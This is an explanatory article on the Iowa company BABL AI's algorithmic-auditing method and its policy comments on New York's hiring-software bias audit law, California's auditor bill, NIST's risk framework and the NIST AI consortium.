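# BABL AI's public policy work on AI accountability and auditing

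## BABL AI and the kind of audit it proposes

BABL AI is a small US company in Iowa City that audits artificial intelligence systems, advises organisations on governing them, and trains auditors. Shea Brown, its chief executive, founded it in 2018. Much of its audit work concerns hiring software, especially the checks for race and gender bias that New York City requires. Since 2022 the company has also tried to influence the rules for such audits in New York, California, Washington and Europe.

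Brown has a doctorate in astrophysics and until recently taught physics and astronomy at the University of Iowa, according to the page on which the company sells its training, BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program*. The team listed on BABL AI's *About Us* page also includes Jovana Davidovic, co-founder and chief ethics officer, and Jeffery Recker. The company's public interventions run as follows:

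- 3 June 2022: a first comment to New York City on its law about hiring software, BABL AI's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022).
- 29 September 2022: a comment to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, from Brown (2022), *Public Comments on Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*.
- 23 October 2022: a second comment to New York, BABL AI's *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022).
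- January 2023: a third comment to New York, from BABL AI, on the city's revised rules.
- 7 December 2023: Werner (2023), in *BABL AI's CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association of Algorithmic Auditors*, announced the new professional body.
- 7 February 2024: NIST (2024) listed BABL AI among the first members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which NIST renamed the NIST AI Consortium in 2026.
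- 3 December 2024: a BABL AI consultant took part in the consortium's plenary, as Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute*, reported.
- 1 April 2025: Brown testified for a bill on AI auditors before California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, as Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, reported.
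- 3 May 2026: an essay on professional standards for AI audits, from Brown (2026), *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*.

The company has also sent recommendations to the European Commission, which it mentions on its training page.

### What the company sells

Most of the audits BABL AI offers correspond to a law or a standard. The list on its *Legal Compliance Audit* page includes New York's Local Law 144, the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act, NIST's risk framework, ISO standards, and two state bills, New Jersey's A4909 and California's AB 331.

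BABL AI's other product is training. Students who want the company's auditor certification take five courses, complete a capstone project, pass an exam and sign a code of conduct. A subscription to all its courses costs $199 a month or $1,999 a year. The company tells students that the certificate programme does not prepare them to audit without supervision from someone more experienced.

BABL AI gains when a government makes audits compulsory. New York's law requires a new audit every year, and Brown (2026), in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, advises software vendors to budget for a continuing relationship with their auditor. A mandate also gives people a reason to pay for auditor training. Brown adds that corporate buyers now ask vendors for audits even where no law requires them.

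*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out the audit method that BABL AI has used in New York since 2022. In their ethics statement, the researchers acknowledge that they all work for a for-profit business and that wide adoption of audits is "a business interest" for them. The paper appeared at an academic conference, but it is best read as the company's statement of its own method. It contains no experiment comparing that method with another.

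### Testing, assurance and certification

If a vendor sells software that scores job applicants, its engineers can run the software on past applications and count how often men and women score above the median. This kind of testing, which specialists call TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), produces evidence about the system.

Assurance goes a step further. An independent practitioner weighs the evidence against stated requirements, called audit criteria, and issues an opinion that other people can rely on. The criteria matter because, as Brown points out, nobody can audit the bare claim that a system is fair. An auditor needs a claim specific enough to assess, such as that the system selects demographic groups at rates within a defined tolerance, measured in a specified way.

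Certifying an organisation's management is different from auditing an AI system. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, a certifier checks whether the organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for handling risk. BSI, the British standards body, has released a companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. Brown thinks companies should have this kind of certificate too, but warns that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, which an auditor of the management system would not catch.

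Assurance engagements come in two types. In an attestation engagement, another party, usually the company under audit, does the measuring, and the practitioner gives assurance on the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. Either can end in reasonable assurance, where the practitioner states a positive opinion, or in limited assurance, where the practitioner states only whether anything has come to light that suggests a material misstatement. These categories come from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. Lam and colleagues loosely adapt the two types of engagement as "indirect verification" and "direct assessment". Their procedure is based on indirect verification, so the company tests its own system and the auditor examines the testing.

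### The audit, step by step

Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit," in which an independent outsider determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria must be public, the audit must aim at compliance with a particular framework, the auditors must have standard training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be published. The proposal allows the audited company to pay the auditor, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

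BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, published by the UK government, describes how the company applies this approach to hiring tools. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024), issued on 12 November 2024, covers an example of such a tool, AI Ranking, which is sold by the recruiting software company Gem. AI Ranking uses a large language model to score résumés against criteria that a recruiter sets, then displays the candidates as a ranked list.

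The audit begins with scoping, in which the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system does and which processes around it matter for the law in question. In practice, BABL AI first asks prospective clients questions to establish whether they have tested their tool enough to qualify for an audit, and gives guidance to those that need more preparation. Gem's audit covered only gender and race or ethnicity, leaving out age, disability and seven other characteristics. Gem had also tested the ranking only at its default weights, which recruiters can change, so the audit does not cover configurations with other weights.

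Lam and colleagues derived fourteen criteria for New York's law. Eight concern the disparate impact analysis, which measures how far outcomes differ between demographic groups. Three concern governance and require that someone in the company be accountable for bias risks, have defined duties, and have carried them out before the audit began. The other three concern a risk assessment. New York explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot trust its numbers without knowing how the company produced them. They give the example of a hiring tool that shows candidates in pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on page one. An auditor who learns of this from the risk assessment can ask whether the company's metric accounts for it.

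Gem then had to supply the evidence, which clients upload to a portal. Gem's own staff had run the test in September 2024. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. Among men, 50.2% scored above the median, compared with 46.5% of women, giving women a ratio of 0.93. Black applicants had a ratio of 0.87, and Black men had the lowest in the report, at 0.83. The criteria require a company to justify the disadvantage if a ratio is below 0.8, though a ratio that low does not itself fail the tool. None of Gem's ratios was below 0.8.

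These figures each leave out more than a quarter of the roughly 15,900 applicants, because Gem did not know the gender of 4,097 or the race or ethnicity of 4,565. The criteria require only that the company disclose how many such applicants there were. If they scored differently from the rest, the true ratios could be higher or lower than the published ones.

During verification, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true. Lam and colleagues suggest examining official communication logs, or watching the company repeat a computation during an interview. For Gem, BABL AI inspected documents and selected samples of the test data, interviewed employees, observed some of the analytical procedures, and questioned the people responsible for governance. The evidence that Gem had assessed its risks was the assessment itself, minutes of its governance group, and oral testimony. The auditors did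 not run their own bias test on the ranking model.

BABL AI then issues an opinion, with a result of "Pass", "Minor Remediations" or "Fail" for each section. Gem passed all three sections, but the opinion is narrower than "pass" suggests. BABL AI concluded that Gem's bias testing and results met the criteria in all material respects. It expressly declined to certify the model as "bias-free" and made no finding on whether New York's law covers the product.

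The last step that matters to outsiders is publishing a report, although Lam and colleagues also propose a certificate recording whether the system passed. They want the public report to show the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. Gem's report includes all three but much less of the auditors' reasoning. For instance, one criterion required the test data to be "within one year" of the start of testing. Gem's data ran from December 2018 to September 2024, but BABL AI marked the criterion as passed and printed no explanation beside it. Perhaps the auditors took the rule to mean that the newest data must be recent, but a reader cannot tell.

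Clients can also overstate the result. In July 2025 BABL AI passed a game-based assessment from the hiring software company Harver, again relying on Harver's own tests and not certifying the model as free of bias. Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the plain-language summary attached to that report, tells job applicants that the audit ensures "our tools are fair and unbiased".

### Relying on the company's own evidence

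A weakness of this kind of audit is that the audited company controls most of what the auditor sees. BABL AI acknowledges in the UK case study that "companies can still lie" despite its procedures, and that they can hide problems or alter test results without the auditors noticing.

Lam and colleagues' main answer is the verification step, backed by auditors trained to judge whether evidence is sufficient and whether a client is trying to game the process. This should catch arithmetic mistakes, missing documents and a governance committee that exists only on paper. It seems much weaker against selective data. If a company leaves out applicants who would make its results look worse, repeating the calculation on the same dataset will give the same reassuring number.

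Lam and colleagues also favor attestation because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their own work impartially. This is a reasonable concern about independence, and accountants share it. But separating the tester from the auditor mainly protects against auditors who judge their own testing too favorably, and does little against a client who supplies misleading evidence. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

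Cost probably explains much of the preference. BABL AI told the UK government that its approach takes less time and money than having auditors do the assessments by hand, and that it reduces the auditors' liability. On *NYC Bias Audit*, its sales page for the New York audit, the company promises clients that they can submit their documents without downloading software or integrating a platform. By April 2026 the company's emphasis had changed from that of the 2024 paper. It was offering both forms of audit, and Brown called the direct engagement "the more thorough path" and said organisations typically need it when they want to show due diligence to outsiders.

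Independence is a further difficulty, because the client pays the auditor. BABL AI's standard reply is that the fee is for assessing compliance and has no bearing on the decision. This reply goes back at least to its May 2023 report on the recruiting company Eightfold, *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144*. Lam and colleagues do not think such promises are enough for the industry as a whole. They write that little or nothing stops an auditor from making its audits as easy to pass as possible, and that companies can look for the most lenient auditor, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. An auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires then risks losing clients to one that does not. They propose that regulators and independent bodies set standards, certify auditors and enforce the rules, but admit that most of this oversight does not yet exist for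 AI. It would also suit BABL AI commercially. If the company is as strict as it says, it gains both from laws that require audits and from laws that hold its cheaper competitors to the same standard.

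## New York's bias audits and California's auditor bill

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

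An audit under this law consists mostly of calculating impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, as in the Gem audit. If a tool selects people instead of scoring them, the ratios compare the share of each group that moves forward. US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York sets no minimum ratio (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025), so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

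The above-median measure can also fail to reflect how recruiters use the scores. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, but all of the top 20 scores belong to one group. The impact ratio is 1.0, yet a recruiter who interviews only the top 20 interviews nobody from the other group.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published a first draft of the detailed rules in September 2022, in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). It issued a revised notice that December and adopted the final rule on 6 April 2023. BABL AI commented in June 2022, when the city was considering penalties for violations, and then on each draft. In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the department lists what it changed at each stage and credits issues that commenters raised, but it names no commenter. The second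 round drew 175 pages of written comments, according to a summary on JD Supra. The documents therefore show where the rules moved closer to BABL AI's requests, but not whether its comments caused those changes.

### Who counts as independent

In the June comment, Brown asked whether a company's internal audit team could count as independent, and whether one firm could both advise a client and audit it. Brown suggested as a model the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that codified independence for financial auditors and restricts the other work they can do for companies they audit.

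The first draft required only that the auditor not be involved in using or developing the tool. BABL AI objected in October that this would let a vendor's own staff audit its product despite a conflict of interest. It added that "developing" might mean anything from building the first model to monitoring it in use. Mike Fetzer had pointed out the problem with in-house auditors five days earlier on the city's comment page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022).

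The December draft disqualified anyone who had helped use, develop or distribute the tool from auditing it. It also disqualified anyone with a job at the vendor or at an employer using the tool, or with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. BABL AI welcomed these exclusions in January, and the city kept the wording in the final rule. BABL AI sells both advice and audits, but the definition doesn't mention consulting fees, so Brown's question about selling both to the same client has no explicit answer.

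Brown had also asked whether an auditor could verify a company's own tests instead of running the tests itself. The final rule does not address this directly. In its worked example, a vendor gives historical data to an independent auditor, who conducts the audit. In BABL AI's audit of Gem, however, Gem's staff did the calculations and BABL AI checked them. The rule does not expressly prohibit this, but the example gives it little support.

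### Which tools the law covers

BABL AI was least successful on the question of which tools need an audit. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The first draft limited that phrase to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule or modify a conclusion reached another way.

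BABL AI warned in October that an employer using a tool that shows recruiters a personality score beside each candidate's résumé could call the score one factor among many and skip the audit. The December draft narrowed the definition slightly by dropping the words "or modify". In January BABL AI asked the city to delete the definition altogether, arguing that employers buy these tools expecting substantial help and that, in its experience, they very rarely use them in any of the ways it listed. The city kept the December wording.

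BABL AI also wanted the city to delete the definition of machine learning and related techniques, because simple algorithms can discriminate too. The final rule keeps the definition but drops the drafts' requirement that developers refine the techniques through cross-validation or with training and testing data. A computer must still help identify the inputs and their relative importance, so a recruiter's hand-written rule that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment would probably remain outside the law.

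Other commenters wanted narrower coverage. Fetzer recommended removing "data analytics" and "statistical modelling", which would leave only what people conventionally call AI and machine learning. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told the city it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and needed data analytics to process them. It asked for a healthcare exemption and said the ten-day notice period would prolong staff shortages. Its complaint was more about delay than bias audits, but a wider definition would have applied the notice period to more tools.

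A commenter who signed as Tim made a broader objection on the page for the second round, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). Tim wrote that recruiters already reject people after looking at a CV for ten seconds and nobody records why, and worried that the law would discourage fairer tests. It seems plausible that a well-designed skills test is fairer than a recruiter, but it is hard to know whether a given tool is fairer without an audit. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and others, who analysed the public comments and found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of an AEDT.

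### Test data and shared audits

A new tool has no data from past candidates to audit, and many vendors never learn their candidates' race or sex. In June, Brown asked the city to accept test data, including synthetic data. Brown also wanted to let employers estimate missing demographic information from other variables, if they rigorously quantified the limitations. In October, BABL AI added that if the city accepted synthetic data, it should guard against data that does not resemble the people the tool will assess.

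The December draft required historical data but allowed test data when there was too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary then had to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. The final rule kept these provisions and added examples. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on test data, while one with three years of adequate records may not. But the rule defines test data as any data that is not historical and requires no check that it resembles data from real applicants. Its data provisions do not mention estimated demographics. Gerchick and colleagues later listed "problematic uses of 'test data'" among the main weaknesses of the published audits.

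Brown had also asked whether an employer could rely on its vendor's audit, given that vendors often customise their software for large clients. Under the December draft and the final rule, an employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it contributed its own. BABL AI welcomed limits on how widely one audit's results could be used, but this limit may achieve little because one employer's results can still be obscured in a large pool. Liz O'Sullivan of the audit firm Parity warned the city in the first round that the combined figures could look fine even if a tool worked fairly for nursing jobs but discriminated in engineering.

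### Combined groups and small numbers

The first draft's examples broke results down by sex and race together, but the text did not say clearly whether auditors had to do this. BABL AI asked the city to settle the question, noting that many vendors had not tested their tools for fairness across combined groups. An invented example shows how much an audit can miss without them:

| Selected | Men | Women | Total |
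|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Hispanic | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The employer selects 40% of men and 40% of women, so the impact ratio by sex is 1.0. It also selects 40% of white and 40% of Hispanic applicants, so the ratio by race is 1.0. But when applicants are grouped by both sex and race, the highest selection rate is 50%, while the rate for white women and Hispanic men is 30%. Those two groups each have an impact ratio of 0.6, far below four-fifths.

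The December draft and the final rule both require separate calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. The final rule also lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must include a justification for the omission and the group's size and selection or scoring rate. O'Sullivan had warned that combined groups can be so small that their figures suggest discrimination without real evidence of it. But a small group barely affects the overall figures for its sex or race, so an auditor who skips it may miss serious discrimination.

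Publishing each group's size helps readers judge this. In January BABL AI asked the city to add applicant numbers to its example of a scoring tool. The final rule went further, requiring every published summary to give the number of applicants in each category and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. For example, in the December draft of the city's sample "culture fit" results, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men had a scoring rate of 75%, tied for the highest in the table, and the April version showed that there were four men in that group. Holistic AI, another company in the field, also commented on small samples in January.

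### Bias outside the model

In its October comment, BABL AI also asked for some minimal risk or impact assessment in every audit. It argued that bias can arise from how employers configure a tool or how recruiters interpret its output. For example, a tool might produce even results at its default settings, but an employer might give extra weight to uninterrupted employment and disadvantage women who had taken time out to raise children. O'Sullivan similarly urged the city to look at vendors' risk controls and at how the software displays candidates.

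Neither the December draft nor the final rule requires a risk assessment. BABL AI did not repeat the request in January, although the audits it sells include a risk assessment.

### Did the definition exempt typical tools?

If BABL AI was right about the definition, few employers would publish audits even though many use hiring software, and that is what researchers have found. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies, as reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*. A later systematic search by Wright and colleagues, described in *Null Compliance* (2024), identified 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, by Gerchick and colleagues' count.

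In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, spent hundreds of hours checking employers' career pages, auditors' websites and search engines. By early November 2024 they had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, and had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software would not be an AEDT even under a broad definition.

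These numbers fit BABL AI's warning but do not prove it. An employer may have no audit online because its tool is exempt, because it is breaking the law, or because it has stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance". Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from a violator. Some audits are also hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public city repository, and they noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. Researchers would have to observe how recruiters use the scores inside companies to learn how many tools the definition exempts.

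Weak enforcement may explain part of the gap. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller criticized, among other things, poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If employers saw little risk of a penalty, some probably ignored the law regardless of its definitions. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

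Across the 13 reports published by employers and covered in *Null Compliance*, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. These audits are unlikely to be typical, because an employer with bad results has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it. Gerchick and colleagues also calculated that many tools could fall below the threshold after allowing for applicants whose sex or race was missing.

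Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. The proposed rules it discusses concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, not the definition of a hiring tool. More investigators could catch employers who break the law but could not act against tools that the law exempts.

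A federal change could also affect how people read the audits. The city described its calculations as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind those guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. New York's rule contains its own formula, so employers would still have to publish impact ratios, but the four-fifths rule, the usual benchmark for judging those ratios, would lose its federal backing.

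### Registering auditors in California

New York's rule disqualifies auditors who are too close to a client, but it does not require auditors to be trained or registered. In January 2023, a commenter named Chris told the city that AI auditing was becoming an industry with its own economic interests and needed to be regulated like financial auditing.

California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, addresses this problem. Werner explains that the bill would require auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before performing AI audits that state law mandates. The state would list enrolled auditors publicly and hold them to standards of competence and impartiality. By this account, the bill's practical effect would depend on how many audits other California laws require.

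In testimony to the Assembly's privacy committee in April 2025, Brown argued that clear criteria for independence, transparency and professional conduct would strengthen trust in AI audits. Brown also represented the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, whose members come from industry, academia and civil society. Brown is a founding member, so the association's presence was not a separate endorsement. The committee sent the bill to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it was still pending when Werner wrote on 8 April 2025.

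A register would tell buyers who is allowed to perform an audit and could let the state exclude auditors who fall short, but it is less clear that it would make audits better. For *Going pro?*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI auditing, standards or training. The interviewees called for some form of accreditation or certification for auditors, but disagreed about who should provide it. They also warned that certification might not make audits consistent enough to be more effective. The group was small and mostly close to the industry, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are, but the disagreements matter for anyone writing eligibility rules. For example, the interviewees agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but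 disagreed about how much of each.

They also disagreed about standards. Some wanted them for consistency, while others found that standards limit what an audit examines. New York illustrates the second concern, because an auditor can meet the city's requirements without asking how recruiters use the scores. O'Sullivan had told the city that such a limited requirement might make clients lose interest in more thorough audits.

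Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks, because auditing an AI system in finance takes different knowledge from auditing one in social media. They also define independence more strictly than New York does, counting an audit as third-party only if the reviewer has no contract with the company under review. By that definition, BABL AI's audits for paying clients are second-party, although BABL AI calls them third-party. Groves and colleagues accept that the distinction can be unclear in practice, and note that in other fields a government or similar institution may appoint the auditor. New York lets employers and vendors choose the auditor.

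## Comments to US federal agencies and membership of NIST's consortium

BABL AI's federal work has mostly concerned voluntary guidance, whereas in New York and California it was trying to change binding rules. Voluntary guidance still matters to auditors because an audit needs criteria and few laws supply them in detail. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary process for managing the risks of AI systems.

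Brown had commented the previous September on the second draft of the framework and on the Playbook, a companion guide to applying it. Brown welcomed the framework partly because it would establish what auditors, regulators and civil society could reasonably expect of organisations. Brown mostly asked for clearer terms and more practical material, and did not ask NIST to require audits or set rules for auditors.

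### Choosing a baseline

In the draft, NIST advised organisations to compare an AI system with the "status quo" when deciding whether to use it. Brown asked NIST to define the term, explain why the comparison matters, and set conditions for choosing a baseline. BABL AI's practice was to assess the risks of an alternative without AI, such as an earlier version of the same system. Brown acknowledged that often no obvious equivalent exists, and asked how an organisation would justify choosing one point in time over another.

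The choice of status quo can decide whether a new system counts as an improvement. Suppose a company's recruiters once screened résumés by hand, with an impact ratio of 0.7 for women. A keyword filter then raised the ratio to 0.9, and a language model that replaced the filter has a ratio of 0.8. The model is better than the recruiters but worse than the filter, so a company that can pick its own status quo will be tempted to pick the recruiters.

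In the final framework, NIST tells organisations to compare expected benefits and costs with "appropriate benchmarks". It also acknowledges that a human baseline is hard to define systematically, because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. Neither passage sets the conditions Brown wanted, so the company in the example could still defend either choice.

### Testing, trade-offs and practical material

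Brown's second request was about TEVV, the technical testing that produces evidence about a system. Engineers have historically used it on products that change little after release, but an AI system may change when its developer retrains it or its input data changes. Brown asked for concrete examples of testing such systems, and for usable material on every stage of their life cycle.

NIST met this request in part. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), a diagram in the final framework shows TEVV, including assessment and audit, occurring throughout a system's lifecycle. NIST also lists typical tasks for each stage, from checking design assumptions to monitoring and recalibrating a system in operation. These descriptions are general, so an auditor still has to decide, for example, whether a test from March still applies to a hiring model that the vendor updated in June.

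Brown also wanted NIST to discuss trade-offs, such as between a system's accuracy and how well people can explain its outputs. The final framework includes nearly the same example, a conflict between predictive accuracy and interpretability, but leaves organisations to decide how to resolve it. Brown warned that readers outside academia might confuse "explainability" with "interpretability", and suggested using only one of the terms or keeping the scholarly language out of the Playbook. NIST kept both terms in the framework.

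Brown also saw procurement as a gap, because many organisations buy AI systems instead of building them. NIST describes procurement tasks in an appendix to the final framework but does not make procurement a stage of the lifecycle. This is a modest result for BABL AI, whose clients are often vendors selling hiring tools to employers, because employers have the most power to demand test results before they sign a contract.

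Brown criticised the Playbook more bluntly, saying it was not distinct enough from the framework, and asked for questionnaires, case studies and an example risk profile that compliance officers and product managers could use immediately. The Playbook now lists suggested actions and questions for organisations to answer in their documentation, and in 2024 NIST published a profile for generative AI. Brown also asked for more depth on privacy, whose meaning depends on context, and for examples of how ideas of fairness differ between cultures.

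Other people commented on the draft too, so these matches do not show that BABL AI caused any of the changes.

Even with every change Brown asked for, the framework would be hard to audit against directly. A joint US–EU roadmap from December 2022 described it as neither a compliance mechanism nor "a checklist intended to be used in isolation". For instance, NIST wants organisations to manage harmful bias but does not specify how to measure it or how much is tolerable, so two auditors could audit against the framework and test quite different things.

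### The NTIA's inquiry into accountability

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Department of Commerce, published 34 questions about how to hold companies accountable for their AI systems. The NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked what evaluations companies should carry out before and after deployment, what would make a certification credible, and whether the government should require audits or licences. It cited existing measures in its Federal Register notice, including New York's hiring law and a similar bill in New Jersey.

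NTIA used "assurance" more loosely than accountants do, to mean reliable evidence, given to outsiders, that a system is legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. A company could provide this evidence through its own governance policies and documentation as well as through audits, so it did not need to hire an independent practitioner.

NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) reports more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Industry supplied roughly 48% of the institutional comments, advocacy nonprofits 37%, and academic and other research organisations 15%. No comment from BABL AI has been found, so its position on the 34 questions is unknown.

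Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, expected audits to have a role in AI like their role in financial accounting, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems*. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), published in March 2024, described accountability as a chain. Companies first disclose information and give outsiders access to their systems. Evaluators then use both to audit the systems or red-team them (deliberately try to make them fail). Finally, regulators, courts or customers act on the results.

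Goodman argued that disclosure does not make a company accountable without the later steps. New York's bias audit law lacks the last step because it sets no minimum impact ratio. An applicant who sees a low ratio might still sue under another law or apply elsewhere.

Goodman also distinguished between checking a company's claims and checking whether a system meets a baseline for trustworthy AI. An auditor can confirm a vendor's claim that its tool is 90% accurate without deciding whether 90% is good enough. Someone has to set the baseline before an auditor can judge that, and Goodman wrote that much more work was needed on standards for evaluation.

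The report ended with eight recommendations. The most relevant to auditors were these:

- Federal agencies should help create guidelines for AI audits and auditors, covering the design and subject of audits, the standards for evaluating systems, and the certification of auditors.
- The government should pay for things that independent evaluators need, including test datasets, computing power and training, and support appropriate access to AI systems.
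- Agencies should require independent evaluation or certification of high-risk systems in some circumstances, if necessary with new legal powers. For some systems this should happen before release and continue afterwards.
- A central body could keep registries of high-risk systems, harmful incidents and audits.
- Government contractors and grant recipients should have to adopt sound assurance practices for the AI they use in that work.

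A registry of audits would address one problem Gerchick and colleagues had in New York, where they had to search employers' websites one by one. Mandatory evaluations would probably matter more to BABL AI's business, but Goodman left agencies to decide when they were needed. The proposed federal role in auditors' qualifications was to help write standards and coordinate certification, whereas California's bill would put auditors on a state register.

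Goodman considered financial assurance, human rights and environmental assessments, food and drug regulation, and cybersecurity as models for AI. A financial auditor gives an opinion on accounts a company has prepared, while a drug regulator can keep a product off the market. BABL AI's audits resemble financial audits. Goodman's proposed pre-release evaluations are closer to drug regulation, at least if an agency can block a system that fails them.

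The recommendations were not binding, and the change of administration removed some of what they relied on. Goodman expected part of the guidance on audits to come from NIST's work under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Goodman had also welcomed NIST's new AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST has continued to work on measuring and testing AI, so the research recommendation fared better than the proposals built around the executive order.

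### What consortium membership involved

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) let outside organisations work with the institute. In November 2023, NIST invited letters of interest from organisations that could contribute expertise, models, data, products or facilities. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST said it would choose participants from those that sent complete letters, on a first-come, first-served basis. Those selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal agency.

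Membership is weak evidence of the quality of BABL AI's audits, because NIST was looking for research partners and did not certify their methods. The first member list includes BABL AI, OpenAI, Google, Deloitte, KPMG and ORCAA, another firm that audits algorithms. Eightfold, a client whose hiring software BABL AI had audited the year before, joined on the same terms as the auditors.

When the consortium started in February 2024, NIST said it would work on guidelines for red-teaming, evaluating what AI systems can do, managing risk, safety and security, and watermarking AI-generated content. Little of this concerned bias in hiring software, BABL AI's main area of audit work. In Werner (2024), *BABL AI Lauds Launch of US AI Safety Institute Consortium*, Brown said more generally that a science of measuring AI systems fitted the company's mission.

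The best record of what BABL AI did as a member is its own account of the plenary on 3 December 2024, a members-only meeting with representatives of 280 organisations. Werner reported that the company's consultant, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, praised NIST's staff and said it was hard to agree on effective practices for general-purpose AI. The account mentions no proposal from BABL AI and no document that the company helped to write.

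Outsiders cannot easily tell whether BABL AI contributed a good deal or almost nothing to the consortium's working groups. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, although the consortium promises on its own page to work openly and transparently.

### The consortium since 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. It kept some of the earlier work but put more weight on measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI, including the promotion of American AI technology. The change followed a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025. NIST set up six task groups:

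- **TEVV zero drafts:** early versions of testing standards, which NIST will hand to private standards bodies to develop.
- **Annotation for AI risks and validity:** tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in a NIST evaluation programme called ARIA.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods:** a list of the main gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI.
- **BENGAL:** work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on problems in language models such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning.
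- **Documentation cards:** standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security:** a group from the original consortium that NIST is restarting.

The groups on testing standards and documentation are the closest to what Brown asked for in 2022. Standard templates could be especially useful in audits like BABL AI's, where the client supplies most of the evidence, because they would make a missing test or an unexplained exclusion easier to notice. A client could still fill them in falsely. None of the six groups' stated subjects is the certification or independence of auditors, so the consortium seems to be working more on the evidence for audits than on the auditors.

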